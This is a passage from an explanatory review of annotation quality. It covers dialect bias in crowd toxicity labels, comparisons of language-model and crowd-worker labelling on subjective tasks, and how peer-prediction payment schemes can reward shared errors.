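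The method can heavily penalize an annotator who sees what the others miss. With the same numbers, if one of the five is replaced by someone who ignores swearing and is right 90% of the time, she will match the cue only 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the time. The method will estimate that she is right 58% of the time and the other four 90% of the time, which is backwards. Her vote will then count about a seventh as much as each of theirs (the weights are the logarithms of 0.58/0.42 and 0.9/0.1), and a platform that dropped workers with low estimated accuracy would drop her first.

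Zhang and colleagues found something similar with a different shared cue. They replaced some workers in real datasets with simulated cheaters, some of whom copied a language model's answers, and then tried to identify the cheaters by their estimated reliability. The Dawid-Skene method did well when few cheaters copied the model, because the copiers stood out from everyone else. On a dataset of preferences between two answers, it did much worse as the copiers' share rose towards 20%.

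### Dialect as a shared cue

The best-documented shared error in toxicity labels involves African American English (AAE), a rule-governed dialect that many African Americans use some or all of the time. Some words that outsiders hear as insults are ordinary in AAE. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "I saw his ass yesterday", which just means "I saw him yesterday". Perspective, a toxicity detector trained on crowd labels, gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%.

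Sap and colleagues took two large sets of tweets that crowd workers had labelled and used word patterns to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in African American English (AAE). This estimate correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in one dataset and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the other. They then trained a classifier on each dataset. The classifier trained on the first dataset wrongly flagged 46% of the inoffensive AAE tweets in its test set as offensive, compared with 9% of the inoffensive tweets in what they call White-aligned English.

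These false alarms are measured against the crowd's labels, so they don't include tweets that the crowd mislabelled. The same classifier matched those labels on 94% of AAE tweets and only 88% of White-aligned ones. Anyone who looked only at accuracy would have thought it worked better on AAE.

A correlation between dialect and toxicity labels doesn't prove that the labels are wrong. The AAE tweets in a dataset could really be more toxic than the others, particularly if its creators searched for tweets containing terms from a hate-speech database, as those of the first dataset did. Sap and colleagues say they assume that tweets are, on average, equally toxic across dialects.

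Their better evidence comes from an experiment in which Mechanical Turk workers judged 1,351 tweets, with five workers per tweet and different workers in each condition. One group saw only the tweet. Another also saw its likely dialect and was told to treat this as a clue to the author's race. A third was asked to consider the author's likely racial background. The table gives the answers for AAE tweets.

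| What workers were told | "Yes, this could be offensive to anyone" |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 42.5% |
| The tweet's likely dialect | 33.1% |
| The author's likely race | 30.1% |

The tweets were the same in all three conditions, so many of the original "yes" answers depended on the workers not thinking about who was speaking. This was hard to see from the agreement rate, because pairs of workers across the experiment agreed 76% of the time on whether a tweet could offend anyone.

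The 30.1% figure may not be the correct one. Sap and colleagues note that workers may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, and that 75% of the workers described themselves as White. Whether the original answers were errors also depends on how we define the true label, Y. The first group may have been right if Y is how offensive the average American finds a tweet with no context. But if Y is whether the tweet's author insulted anyone, a label that changes when workers learn the author's dialect is much harder to defend.

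Later work suggests the problem wasn't confined to these datasets. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five labelled Twitter datasets in 2019, and all five flagged AAE tweets as abusive substantially more often than tweets in standard English.

Another way to look for a shared error is to ask people who know the dialect. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected emotion labels for 875 tweets from Los Angeles. For tweets with many features of AAE, they treated the labels of African American annotators fluent in AAE as correct. By that standard, SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, wrongly detected anger in 60% of the AAE-heavy tweets without anger, compared with 25% for the other tweets. Both the models and the annotators who didn't speak AAE relied more on profanity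 than the fluent annotators did, as in the swearing example above. On AAE-heavy tweets, the non-speakers reported more disgust than the fluent annotators but less of the other emotions, so they didn't simply see more hostility everywhere.

Dorn and colleagues had only three fluent annotators, and about a quarter of the AAE-heavy tweets had a label from just one of them, so they call their labels "silver" rather than gold. It is also unclear which annotators a project should recruit. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that annotators' racist beliefs helped explain why they rated AAE posts as toxic, but that their own race made no difference to these ratings, contrary to what the researchers expected. Perhaps fluency in the dialect matters more than race, though these two studies aren't enough to show that.

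Language models often have the same bias, so a new model may resemble the word-flagger more than the model that uses the whole comment. For *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) wrote 20 short messages in both standard English and AAE, keeping the content identical, and had 19 models label them. Eighteen of the models called the AAE versions toxic more often, and the average gap across all 19 was 9 percentage points. The messages are artificial and there are only 20 pairs, but the test works without anyone knowing the true label of any message. If two messages mean the same thing and a model calls only one of them toxic, it has mislabeled one of them under any definition of toxicity based on meaning. Törnberg thinks that the usual check, comparing a model's labels with human gold labels on a small sample, is unlikely to reveal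 this bias. If the people who wrote the gold labels react to the dialect in the same way, the biased model will match them.

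## Do language models now label subjective text better than crowd workers?

Within a few months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, researchers were claiming that it labelled text better than crowd workers. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) with Mechanical Turk workers who used the same codebook to label tweets and news articles, mostly about how platforms moderate content. The tasks ranged from fairly objective ones, such as picking a text's topic, to ones that took more judgement, such as deciding whether a text framed content moderation as a problem or a solution. On average, ChatGPT's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than the workers', and its labels cost about a thirtieth as much.

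A label counted as correct if it matched the one that two trained political science students had agreed on, and texts on which they disagreed were excluded. This test can show that a model is better than crowd workers, but not that it is better than the students, because a model that gave the correct label when both students were wrong would be marked wrong. The excluded texts were also probably the most subjective ones.

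Only two workers labelled each text, so the comparison was with individual workers rather than a majority vote. Voting probably wouldn't have closed such a large gap. If a worker is right 55% of the time on a two-label task and a model is right 80% of the time, a majority of five independent workers would be right 59% of the time, closing only 4 points of the 25-point gap.

Gilardi and colleagues also found that two runs of ChatGPT gave the same label at least 91% of the time, compared with 79% for two students and 56% for two crowd workers. This is weaker evidence of label quality than it looks, because two runs of one model are more like one person answering twice than like two annotators. Consistent labels also aren't necessarily accurate, since a program that only flags swear words would give the same labels every time.

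Törnberg (2023), in *ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages*, claimed that GPT-4 outperformed experts as well as crowd workers at identifying a Twitter user's political affiliation from a tweet. Affiliation is a fact about the user, so a model can be right even when every annotator is wrong. The result is a poor guide to labelling toxicity or humour, where there is usually no such fact to check.

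Later work supports the early claims best on relatively objective tasks. According to the literature review in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026), models match or beat crowd workers on many of these tasks, such as finding names in a text. On more subjective tasks, particularly in social science, studies have found that models perform worse and less consistently.

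### People and models on fourteen political science tasks

Nakamura and colleagues tested a much wider range of tasks, and they didn't assume that any human label was correct. They took 13 tasks from articles published in three leading political science journals between 2018 and 2025. They added a fourteenth, on whether speakers treat climate change as a security threat, because models are unlikely to have seen much about that concept in training. Each task was to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text uses moral rhetoric, for each of 100 randomly chosen texts.

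The three researchers, all PhD students, each coded every text separately. Thirteen models coded the same texts using the same codebooks. The oldest model was Mistral 7B (May 2024) and the newest was GPT-5.5 (April 2026). The others included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and several small open models.

Alpha among the three coders ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02, slightly worse than chance, for emotive rhetoric. Nakamura and colleagues split the tasks into two groups of seven by whether alpha was above or below 0.4.

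| | Average alpha among the coders | Average alpha between a model and the coders (all models except Mistral 7B) |
|---|---|---|
| More reliable tasks | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Less reliable tasks | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

On the less reliable tasks, every model except the oldest agreed with the coders slightly or substantially more than the coders agreed with one another. We'd expect this if the models were better than the coders. For example, two people who are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors, would agree with each other 58% of the time, while a model that is right 80% of the time would agree with each of them 62% of the time.

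A bad model can also match or exceed human agreement. In the shared-cue example, where annotators agree with one another 82% of the time, the model that flags swear words agrees with each of them 90% of the time, while the much more accurate model does so only 55% of the time. So high agreement doesn't show that a model is better than people or rule out errors that they share. Nakamura and colleagues claim only that models and people are "observationally equivalent", which they think leaves little reason to prefer careful human coders on quality alone.

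The coders may also not have been a demanding benchmark. They had no training or pilot round and never discussed difficult cases. This kept the comparison fair, since the models had only the codebook too, but Nakamura and colleagues concede that a trained team would probably have agreed more. The coders also designed the study and knew what it was testing. GPT-5.5 helped draft the codebooks, which could conceivably have made them easier for models to follow.

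To address some of these worries, they repeated the exercise on three more datasets with detailed codebooks written by other researchers. On nostalgic rhetoric, agreement (alpha) was 0.56 among the original coders and 0.54 between GPT-5.5 and those coders. The result was similar for a second dataset.

The third dataset contains reports of political violence in Pakistan, sorted into twelve categories. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached alphas of 0.64 and 0.67 with the original labels, compared with 0.46 for the three researchers. The dataset dates from 2015, so the models may have seen some of it in training. If they didn't, these results are fairly good evidence that they can apply a long codebook more faithfully than careful people who haven't been trained to use it.

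### Disagreement about the same texts

If a model made mistakes that people don't make, we'd expect it to disagree with people on texts that people find easy. Nakamura and colleagues tested this by comparing each model's labels with one coder's, separating texts on which the other two coders agreed from those on which they didn't. On the more reliable tasks, models matched the coder about 89% of the time when the other two agreed and 66% when they didn't. On the less reliable tasks, the figures were 81% and 65%.

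The models also disagreed with one another on these texts. If we draw two of the 13 models' labels at random, with replacement, the chance that they differ is 7.5% on texts where the coders were unanimous and 25% on texts that split them. (These are the figures for the more reliable tasks, and those for the less reliable tasks are similar.)

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts or coding rules. But difficult texts could produce the same pattern. A coded insult has a definite meaning, but people who know that meaning label it differently from people who don't, and models might disagree in the same way.

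Experts can help separate the two explanations, because they should be able to agree on how to label a text that is merely difficult. Nakamura and colleagues recruited five specialists to code 20 texts from either the climate security task or a task on fiscal policy. The specialists agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where the models mostly agreed, but only 60% of the time on the texts where the models disagreed most. This favours ambiguity as the explanation, at least for these few texts, although a text that every coder and model misread in the same way would still look clear.

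Rewriting the rules tests ambiguity more directly. Nakamura and colleagues wrote a codebook for judging whether a text concerns an adversary's domestic politics, with clearer definitions, explicit inclusion and exclusion rules, and guidance for mixed cases. Alpha among the coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Several models also reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the coders, although Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B did worse with the longer instructions.

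The coders had written the new rules themselves and were coding the same texts a second time, so their improvement may be inflated. But the models had no such advantage, and most of the recent ones improved too. Much of the original disagreement was evidently about what the question meant.

Clearer rules don't necessarily produce better labels, as the keyword-counting example showed. Nakamura and colleagues warn that forcing unclear texts into a category can raise agreement but lower validity. For texts that remain ambiguous, they suggest reporting a range of possible results.

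### One crowd worker or a majority of them?

Nakamura and colleagues also recruited 165 American crowd workers and disabled copying and pasting to discourage them from asking a model. Each worker coded 20 texts from one task, half from those the models had agreed on most and half from those they had agreed on least. The average alpha between a worker and the three coders was 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the models. The models agreed with the coders more than the workers did on 11 of the 14 tasks. On one of the others, which concerned claims that Western countries are dysfunctional, the workers agreed with the coders much more than the models did, with an alpha of 0.43 compared with 0.22.

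The workers seem to have fallen behind the models mainly on the easier texts. Where the models agreed, they matched the specialists about 90% of the time, compared with 68% for the workers. Where the models disagreed, they matched the specialists 56% of the time, compared with 66% for the workers. With so few texts, the workers' lead could easily be luck, but there is no sign that the models were better on the texts that most needed judgement.

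The clearer codebook helped the workers agree with one another, raising alpha among them from 0.05 to 0.36. Their raw agreement with the coders rose from 60% to 66%, but this increase was not statistically significant, with only 10 workers using the old codebook and 12 using the new one.

All these figures describe individual workers, but a gold label usually comes from a vote. When Nakamura and colleagues combined their own three sets of labels by majority vote, the models' alpha with the combined labels was 0.08 higher than their average alpha with the individual coders. If voting raised the workers' alpha by a similar amount, it would close more than half of their 0.13 deficit. The gain might well be larger, since the workers' individual labels were noisier.

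*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of German TikTok comments, gives a better idea of what voting can do. An expert relabelled 120 items for hate speech without seeing the crowd's labels, and matched the crowd majority on 88% of them and on 96% of those where the crowd was unanimous. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement like alpha, was 0.73 between the expert and the majority. It averaged 0.65 between the expert and individual workers, and only 0.47 between the workers themselves. At least by this expert's standard, mediocre workers produced fairly good labels when their votes were combined.

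*SEER* (2025) asked models and crowd workers to find the words in a text that express an emotion. It compared their answers with expert labels using F1 scores, which combine the share of answers that are right with the share of right answers found. Many models beat the average worker, but only Qwen3-32B beat the best of three workers' answers for each text, and only slightly, on the task with shorter texts. On longer texts, the best worker answers were ahead by about 0.1.

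Picking the best worker for each text requires already knowing the expert labels, so this is an upper limit on what a buyer could get from the three workers. It does show that at least one of them often had the right answer, even when most models beat the typical worker.

Majority voting won't help if most of a panel misunderstands the task. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), which concerned opinions about particular aspects of a product or service, two annotators misread the guidelines and assigned a sentiment to every available category. If those two were on a panel of three, they would outvote the one annotator who understood the guidelines. A model that followed the guidelines could label more accurately than that panel, but we could tell only by comparing both with a separate set of expert labels.

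### Hate speech and satire

*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) compared six language models with 34 experienced Mechanical Turk workers at deciding whether posts about the 2024 American election contained conspiracy, sensationalism, hate speech, speculation or satire. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. The best combinations of models had an average alpha of 0.70, compared with 0.62 for the best sets of human labels.

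Higher alpha again shows only that the models were more consistent. When Wang and colleagues treated the human labels as ground truth, the models' recall ranged from 0.68 for satire to 0.90 for speculation. Recall is the share of posts with a given human label that the models also gave that label, so a model could score 1 by applying the label to every post. This comparison also could not show that the models were better than the workers, because the workers' labels were the reference. If workers labeled a post satire and the models didn't, the models may have missed the satire, or the workers may have misread a sincere post.

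In *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026) are much less optimistic about models. They tested 17 models on 5,000 Bangla comments from X, Facebook and YouTube, each with a human gold label. Even some fairly large models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, often had F1 scores below 0.45, and larger models were not consistently better than smaller ones.

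No model could have beaten people in this test either. The categories also overlap. For example, one comment says that a man named Papon should be beaten with shoes and thrown out of the BCB. Its gold label is "violence", but the available labels "harassment" and "offensive" would also be reasonable. We can't tell how poor a score of 0.45 is without knowing how often a second careful person would choose the same category. The models are also fairly old. The newest came out around the start of 2025, more than a year before GPT-5.5.

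Hasan and colleagues also ran a test that relies less on the gold labels. They gave a model the same comment twice, telling it first that it was a female annotator and then that it was a male one, and counted a change of label as bias. If a codebook determines the true label, at least one of the two answers must be wrong, just as when a model labels the same message differently in standard English and AAE. But if the aim is to capture how different people see a comment, the change may be a reasonable response to the prompt. The models also change their labels when the instructions are reworded slightly, which is harder to justify.

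### Emotion, evaluation and taste

In *Emotion is Not Just a Label* (2026), three people and three models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3-27B and Qwen 3 32B) judged the emotion in 1,350 passages. All three models agreed on 85% of passages, while all three people agreed on 63%. Yet the models' majority matched the people's majority on only 58% of passages. This rose to only 66% when all three models agreed.

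The paper describes the 58% as slightly below agreement among the people, but that agreement required all three people to give the same answer, which is harder than getting two to agree. If the people split two to one whenever they weren't unanimous, any two of them agreed about 75% of the time on average, so the models were further from the people than the paper suggests. The models clearly shared something that the people lacked, perhaps a better reading of the passages or a common mistake, but we can't tell which from either group's majority answers.

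Emotion labeling is one of the few subjective tasks where we can sometimes ask someone with better information, the speaker. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (2026) tested models trained on observers' ratings of emotion in recorded speech. The models predicted observers' ratings in other datasets well, but predicted speakers' ratings of their own emotions much less well. On one of two datasets, which consisted of monologues, their predictions of self-reports were unreliable. Observers can apparently agree about an emotion that the speaker doesn't report, so a model that beats crowd workers at predicting other observers' ratings may be no better at predicting how the speaker feels.

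Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, studied a task that depends more on a codebook. Twenty-four linguistics students read sentences from TED talks and decided whether each expressed a feeling, judged someone's behaviour or evaluated a thing. They did this during a semester-long class that also trained them for the task, but they did not agree well. A senior researcher then labelled 440 sentences as the gold standard. Three language models agreed more with her labels than with the students', and the best result, after fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task), was an F1 score of 0.77.

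The senior researcher's labels were the reference, so the comparison could show that a model was better than the students but not that it was better than the senior researcher. With only one expert, we also don't know how much of the remaining gap was model error. Imamovic and colleagues cite an older study of book reviews in which two annotators, scored against each other, had F-scores of only 0.52 to 0.59 on the same three categories. That study let people mark individual expressions instead of whole sentences, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but 0.77 may be close to what a second expert would achieve.

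He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, test without gold labels whether a model can replace a human annotator. They replace one annotator at a time with a model, recalculate the group's alpha, and test whether the change is small enough to ignore. A low p-value here is evidence that it is. On MovieLens, a set of film ratings, the p-value was 0.004, so the model passed. On PolitiFact, a set of political statements, it was 0.155, so the test did not establish that the change was small enough to ignore.

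A bad model can pass this test if people don't agree much with each other. Suppose five people rate films and the average alpha between pairs is 0.1. If we replace one person with someone who answers at random, 4 of the 10 pairs drop to about zero, so the group's alpha falls only to about 0.06. If the average had been 0.8, it would have fallen to about 0.48. Film ratings are also personal preferences, so fitting into the group doesn't show that a model can predict a particular viewer's ratings.

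### Accurate labels and wrong conclusions

Researchers often use labels to compare groups, for example to find out whether one party's supporters post more toxic comments than another's. A model with high overall accuracy can still get this comparison wrong if its error rates differ between the groups. Suppose a model labels 1,000 comments from each party's supporters, and 20% of each group's comments are toxic. It catches 90% of the toxic comments in both groups, but wrongly flags 5% of one group's harmless comments and 10% of the other's. The model is 92% accurate overall, yet it flags 22% of the first group's comments and 26% of the second's. That difference is statistically significant even though the true rates are equal, and labelling more comments would make the false result look more certain.

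In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often labels from language models lead to wrong conclusions. They had 18 models label texts for 37 social science tasks, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. Labels from the best models led to the wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, and labels from the smallest models for about half. The tests missed real differences more often than they found false ones. The risk of a wrong conclusion was about 5% for detecting humour and over 65% for classifying ideology and framing with some models and prompts.

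A conclusion counts as wrong here if it differs from the one that the ground-truth labels support, and those labels come from people. If the people were biased against one group and the model was not, the disagreement would still count as the model's error. So we can't conclude from the 31% that models are worse than crowd workers. We'd need to know how often a second set of human labels would have changed the conclusion. It surely would have sometimes, especially when a result was close to the significance threshold. Baumann and colleagues found error rates approaching 70% near that threshold.

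The same problem affects their finding that 100 human labels produce fewer false positives than a much larger set of model labels. The false positive rate was around 10% with the human labels alone and 30% to 40% when researchers combined human and model labels without a statistical correction. But the human labels come from the set that defines the right answer, so they can lead to a false positive only because there are too few of them. The model's labels can also lead to a result that is counted as a false positive because they differ from mistaken human labels.

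Some of their evidence doesn't depend on the human labels being right. For 68% of the hypotheses with a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference in the opposite direction. Opposite conclusions from the same texts can't both be right. A researcher who happens to choose the wrong combination may have no way of noticing, and a dishonest researcher could try several and report the most convenient result.

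Baumann and colleagues found that more capable models carried less risk, so the risk for newer ones may be below 31%. But they found no correlation between the risk and how well human annotators agreed on a task, so labelling by a model can produce misleading results even on tasks that people find easy.

The table below lists the main comparisons, including whom a model could have outscored given the reference.

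| Study | Task | Models | Reference | Whom a model could outscore | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilardi and colleagues | Relevance, topic, stance and framing | gpt-3.5-turbo | Trained students, where two agreed | Crowd workers | About 25 points more accurate than workers |
| Törnberg (2023) | Political affiliation of a tweet's author | GPT-4 | The author's affiliation | Anyone | Beat experts and crowd workers |
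| Nakamura and colleagues | 14 political science tasks | 13, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Agreement with three untrained coders | Crowd workers | Recent models about as close to the coders as the coders were to one another; workers less close |
| *SEER* | Words that express emotion | Several, including Qwen3-32B | Expert labels | Crowd workers | Many beat the average worker; one slightly beat the best of three, on one task |
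| Wang and colleagues | Hate speech, satire and three other labels | Six, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Crowd labels | Nobody | Recall of 0.68 to 0.90 |
| Hasan and colleagues | Bangla hate speech | 17, including GPT-4o mini and o1 | Human gold labels | Nobody | F1 often below 0.45, even for some larger models |
| *Emotion is Not Just a Label* | Emotion in passages | Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3-27B, Qwen 3 32B | Majority of three people | Nobody | Majorities matched on 58% of passages |
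| Imamovic and colleagues | Evaluative language | Three language models | One senior researcher | Students | Best F1 of 0.77 |
| He and colleagues | Film ratings and political statements | A language model | Agreement within a human group | Nobody | Fitted in on films; not established on political statements |
| Baumann and colleagues | 37 social science tasks | 18 models | Conclusions from human labels | Nobody | About 31% of conclusions wrong for the best models |

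## How do payment schemes reward annotators for agreeing?

A requester usually can't see whether annotators read each comment or just clicked through, and she can't pay them for correct answers because she doesn't have the true labels. But she does have several people's answers to the same items. Amazon's review policy uses these in the simplest way, by approving workers who match the majority.

Peer prediction schemes score a person's answers by their statistical relation to other people's answers, without using true labels. Economists and computer scientists designed them to avoid two faults of simple matching, which discourages honest minority answers and pays people who do no work. These schemes still reward shared errors, though, and can pay an accurate annotator much less than an inaccurate one.

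### Paying for honest minority answers

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gave peer prediction its name. In its example, half of all products are good and half are bad. Buyers have a good experience with 85% of the good products and 45% of the bad ones. A buyer who has a bad experience should still think the next buyer has a 54% chance of a good one. If she earns money only for matching the next buyer's report, she should lie and report a good experience.

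Miller and colleagues instead treat her report as a prediction. A report of a bad experience implies a 54% chance that the next buyer will report a good one, and a report of a good experience implies a 71% chance. The scheme then scores her on the probability she implicitly gave to what the next buyer actually reported. If the score is the natural logarithm of that probability, she can expect −0.69 for honestly reporting her bad experience and −0.75 for lying. (The organiser can add a constant to make the payments positive, or multiply them to cover the cost of effort, without changing which answer pays best.)

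This works only if she expects the next buyer to be honest. If all buyers always report a good experience, even without trying the product, each scores ln 0.71 = −0.34, which beats the average of −0.63 from honest reports. The organiser also needs to know figures like the 85% and 45%, which is difficult with a new kind of task.

### Correlated agreement, step by step

*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) addressed the problem of annotators who make no effort. A buyer forms an opinion of a product by using it, but a crowd worker forms an opinion of a comment only because she is paid to. She may well give every comment the same label to avoid the work.

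Dasgupta and Ghosh's solution relies on each worker labelling several items. Two people who read the comments will agree more often about the same comment than about two different comments, while two people who always answer "not toxic" will agree equally often in both cases. So the scheme pays workers for agreeing on the same item and deducts for agreement across different items.

Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, extended this to tasks with more than two labels and called the result correlated agreement (CA). Suppose one annotator has labelled comments A and B, and another has labelled B, C and D. With two labels, the scheme works as follows:

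1. Choose a comment that both have labelled, here B, as the bonus item. Each annotator earns 1 if their labels for it match and 0 if they don't.
2. Choose a different comment from each annotator as the penalty items, here A from the first and either C or D from the second. If the label for A matches the label for the other comment, each annotator loses 1.
3. Add up the results over all the bonus items. Annotators must not know in advance which items will be used for the bonus and which for the penalty.

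Suppose both annotators call B toxic, the first calls A not toxic, and the second calls C not toxic and D toxic. They earn 1 for agreeing on B. The scheme then compares the first annotator's label for A with the second's label for either C or D, with equal probability. They lose 1 if it picks C, because the labels match, and nothing if it picks D, so their expected payment is 0.5. If both had called everything toxic, they would have earned 1 for B and always lost 1, leaving them with 0.

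The subtraction matters most when one label is rare. Suppose 5% of comments are toxic and careful annotators are right 90% of the time, with independent errors. Two careful annotators agree on 82% of comments. But each answers "not toxic" 86% of the time, so someone who always gives that answer matches a careful annotator on 86% of comments and earns more under simple matching.

Under CA, an annotator who always answers "not toxic" matches a careful annotator 86% of the time whether they label the same comment or different ones, so she earns 0.86 − 0.86 = 0. Two careful annotators match 82% of the time on the same comment and 75.9% of the time on different comments (0.14² + 0.86²), so each earns 0.82 − 0.759 = 0.061. This is small, but the requester can multiply all the payments until reading is worth the effort, and anyone who ignores the comments, including someone who answers at random,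 will still earn nothing on average.

Counting only exact matches causes another problem when there are more than two labels. If the options include "toxic" and "very toxic", two annotators can match more often by answering "toxic" whenever either label seems right. CA removes this incentive by counting two labels as agreeing if annotators give that pair more often to the same item than to different items, but it sometimes can't distinguish similar labels. Shnayder and colleagues examined 104 peer-grading questions from online courses and found that the condition under which exact matching works held for only about a third of questions with three options and for none of those with more.

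They proved that under CA no combination of strategies pays more than honest reporting, and that ignoring the items always pays less. But the proof assumes that each annotator can form only one impression of each item, and chooses only whether to form it and what to report. An annotator who reports an impression based on a misleading cue therefore still counts as honest.

### Scoring the shared-cue example

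In the shared-cue example, annotators who mostly judge by swear words agree on the same comment 82% of the time. They agree across different comments 50% of the time, so each earns 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32. (This is closely related to Krippendorff's alpha, which here is the same 0.32 divided by the expected disagreement of 0.50.)

Now suppose one annotator ignores the cue, reads the comments and is right 95% of the time. Her colleagues are right only 58% of the time, so she matches them when both are right or both are wrong:

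0.95 × 0.58 + 0.05 × 0.42 = 0.572

She earns 0.572 − 0.50 = 0.072, less than a quarter of what her colleagues earn. The table compares her with other annotators who might join the same crowd.

| Annotator | Right about the true label | Matches an ordinary annotator | CA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the cue | 60% | 90% | 0.400 |
| Ordinary annotator | 58% | 82% | 0.320 |
| Always right | 100% | 58% | 0.080 |
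| Right 95% of the time, ignoring the cue | 95% | 57.2% | 0.072 |
| Always answers "not toxic" | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Even a perfect annotator can earn only 0.08. She can raise her pay most by looking for swear words instead of reading. Multiplying the payments would only strengthen this incentive.

A careful annotator would earn more in a more careful crowd. Two annotators who are each right 95% of the time, with independent errors, agree 90.5% of the time and earn 0.405 each. Ignoring the effort involved, if ordinary and careful annotators are paired at random, careful reading pays better once about 43% of the crowd does it. Below that share, each careful reader would earn more by following the cue as the others do, so a crowd that starts out following the cue is likely to continue.

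Paying for agreement may also create a new shared error. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, analysed people who form a graded impression but have to give one of two answers. Suppose annotators rate severity on a scale centred on 0, and the instructions say to call anything above 0.1 toxic. In one of the paper's examples, an annotator whose impression is 0.11 should think there is only a 48% chance that a colleague's is above 0.1, because part of her own impression is noise. If she is paid for matching, she should answer "not toxic". Once annotators do this for comments just above 0.1, the effective threshold rises, and the same reasoning applies to comments just above the new threshold, until everyone answers "not toxic" to everything.

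Dasgupta and Ghosh's penalty can prevent this collapse. But it often leaves only one line that annotators have no reason to move away from, and that line depends on the spread of their impressions rather than on the instructions. They could therefore settle on a stricter or looser definition than the codebook's and still be paid for agreeing on it. All this assumes that annotators respond to small differences in expected pay, which many crowd workers probably don't.

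### Why no scheme based on reports alone can solve this

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) showed that the problem isn't specific to CA. Its main example is students grading one another's essays. Each student can obtain two signals about an essay. The high-quality signal is her judgement after reading it properly, which takes effort. The low-quality signal is something she can notice at a glance, such as the essay's length or formatting. In the simplest version of the model, the low-quality signal takes no effort, is the same for every student and is unrelated to the essay's quality.

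The argument applies to any scheme that calculates payments only from people's reports and doesn't require the organiser to know the signals' statistics in advance. Suppose such a scheme can get people to report either of two signals honestly, and that one pays at least as well as the other because of how people's reports correlate. That signal may not be the one the organiser wants. In some settings it will be the essay's length, and students will earn at least as much by reporting length as by reporting quality.

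Accounting for effort makes the result stronger. Even if the two signals have exactly the same statistics, and so pay the same, the students would all be better off judging by length because reading the essays takes more work.

The careful crowd and the cue-following crowd compared earlier are an example of this. Their labels show identical patterns, so they earn the same pay, and the careful crowd is worse off because it put in the effort of reading. Asking people for predictions as well as answers doesn't avoid this result, because the predictions are also just reports.

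Gao and colleagues' result still allows careful reading to pay best if careful readers agree with one another much more strongly than people who use the low-effort signal. The organiser can't guarantee this, especially if annotators can coordinate perfectly. If everyone in the shared-cue example always followed the cue, they would agree on every comment and earn 0.50 each, more than the 0.405 earned by a crowd that is right 95% of the time. Zhang and colleagues' conditioned version of CA is meant to discount a newer low-effort signal, a language model's answer.

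### Checking some answers and paying a flat rate for the rest

Gao and colleagues instead recommend a simple scheme in which a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, judges a random sample of the items. Annotators' pay for those items depends on how well they match the evaluator, and they receive a flat rate for the others. No annotator's pay depends on what the others do, so if honest effort pays best for one annotator, it does so however the others behave.

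We can calculate how often a trusted evaluator must check comments to make careful reading worthwhile. Suppose she is always right, a match with her pays $1, and reading a comment properly takes effort that the annotator values at 7 cents. A careful reader matches her 95% of the time, while someone who always follows the cue matches her 60% of the time. Careful reading therefore earns an average of 35 cents more per checked comment, so it is worth the effort if she checks at least 7/35, or 20%, of the comments.

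Gao and colleagues found that paying for peer agreement on unchecked comments, instead of a flat rate, increases the number of checks an organiser needs. Suppose the organiser pays $1 times the CA score for each unchecked comment, and everyone else always follows the cue. Someone who switches to careful reading gains 35 cents on each checked comment but loses 41 cents on each unchecked one, because her CA score falls from 0.50 to 0.09. Switching is worthwhile only if the evaluator checks at least about 63% of comments.

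The organiser could aim only for a whole crowd of careful readers to earn more than a whole crowd of cue followers, even if no individual would gain by switching alone. This weaker goal still requires checking about 37% of comments, nearly twice as many as under the flat-rate scheme, because some of the checks only offset the incentive that peer payments create to follow the cue.

Gao and colleagues' proof requires that, without checks, people would earn more by reporting the low-effort signal than by reading honestly, even if reading took no effort. They show that this holds for every scheme they knew of that didn't need advance knowledge of the signals, when the low-effort signal is the same for everyone and takes each value equally often. This test is perhaps harsh, since real cues are rarely identical for everyone. Gao and colleagues also count only the checks as an expense, not the rewards,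 because students receive grades rather than money.

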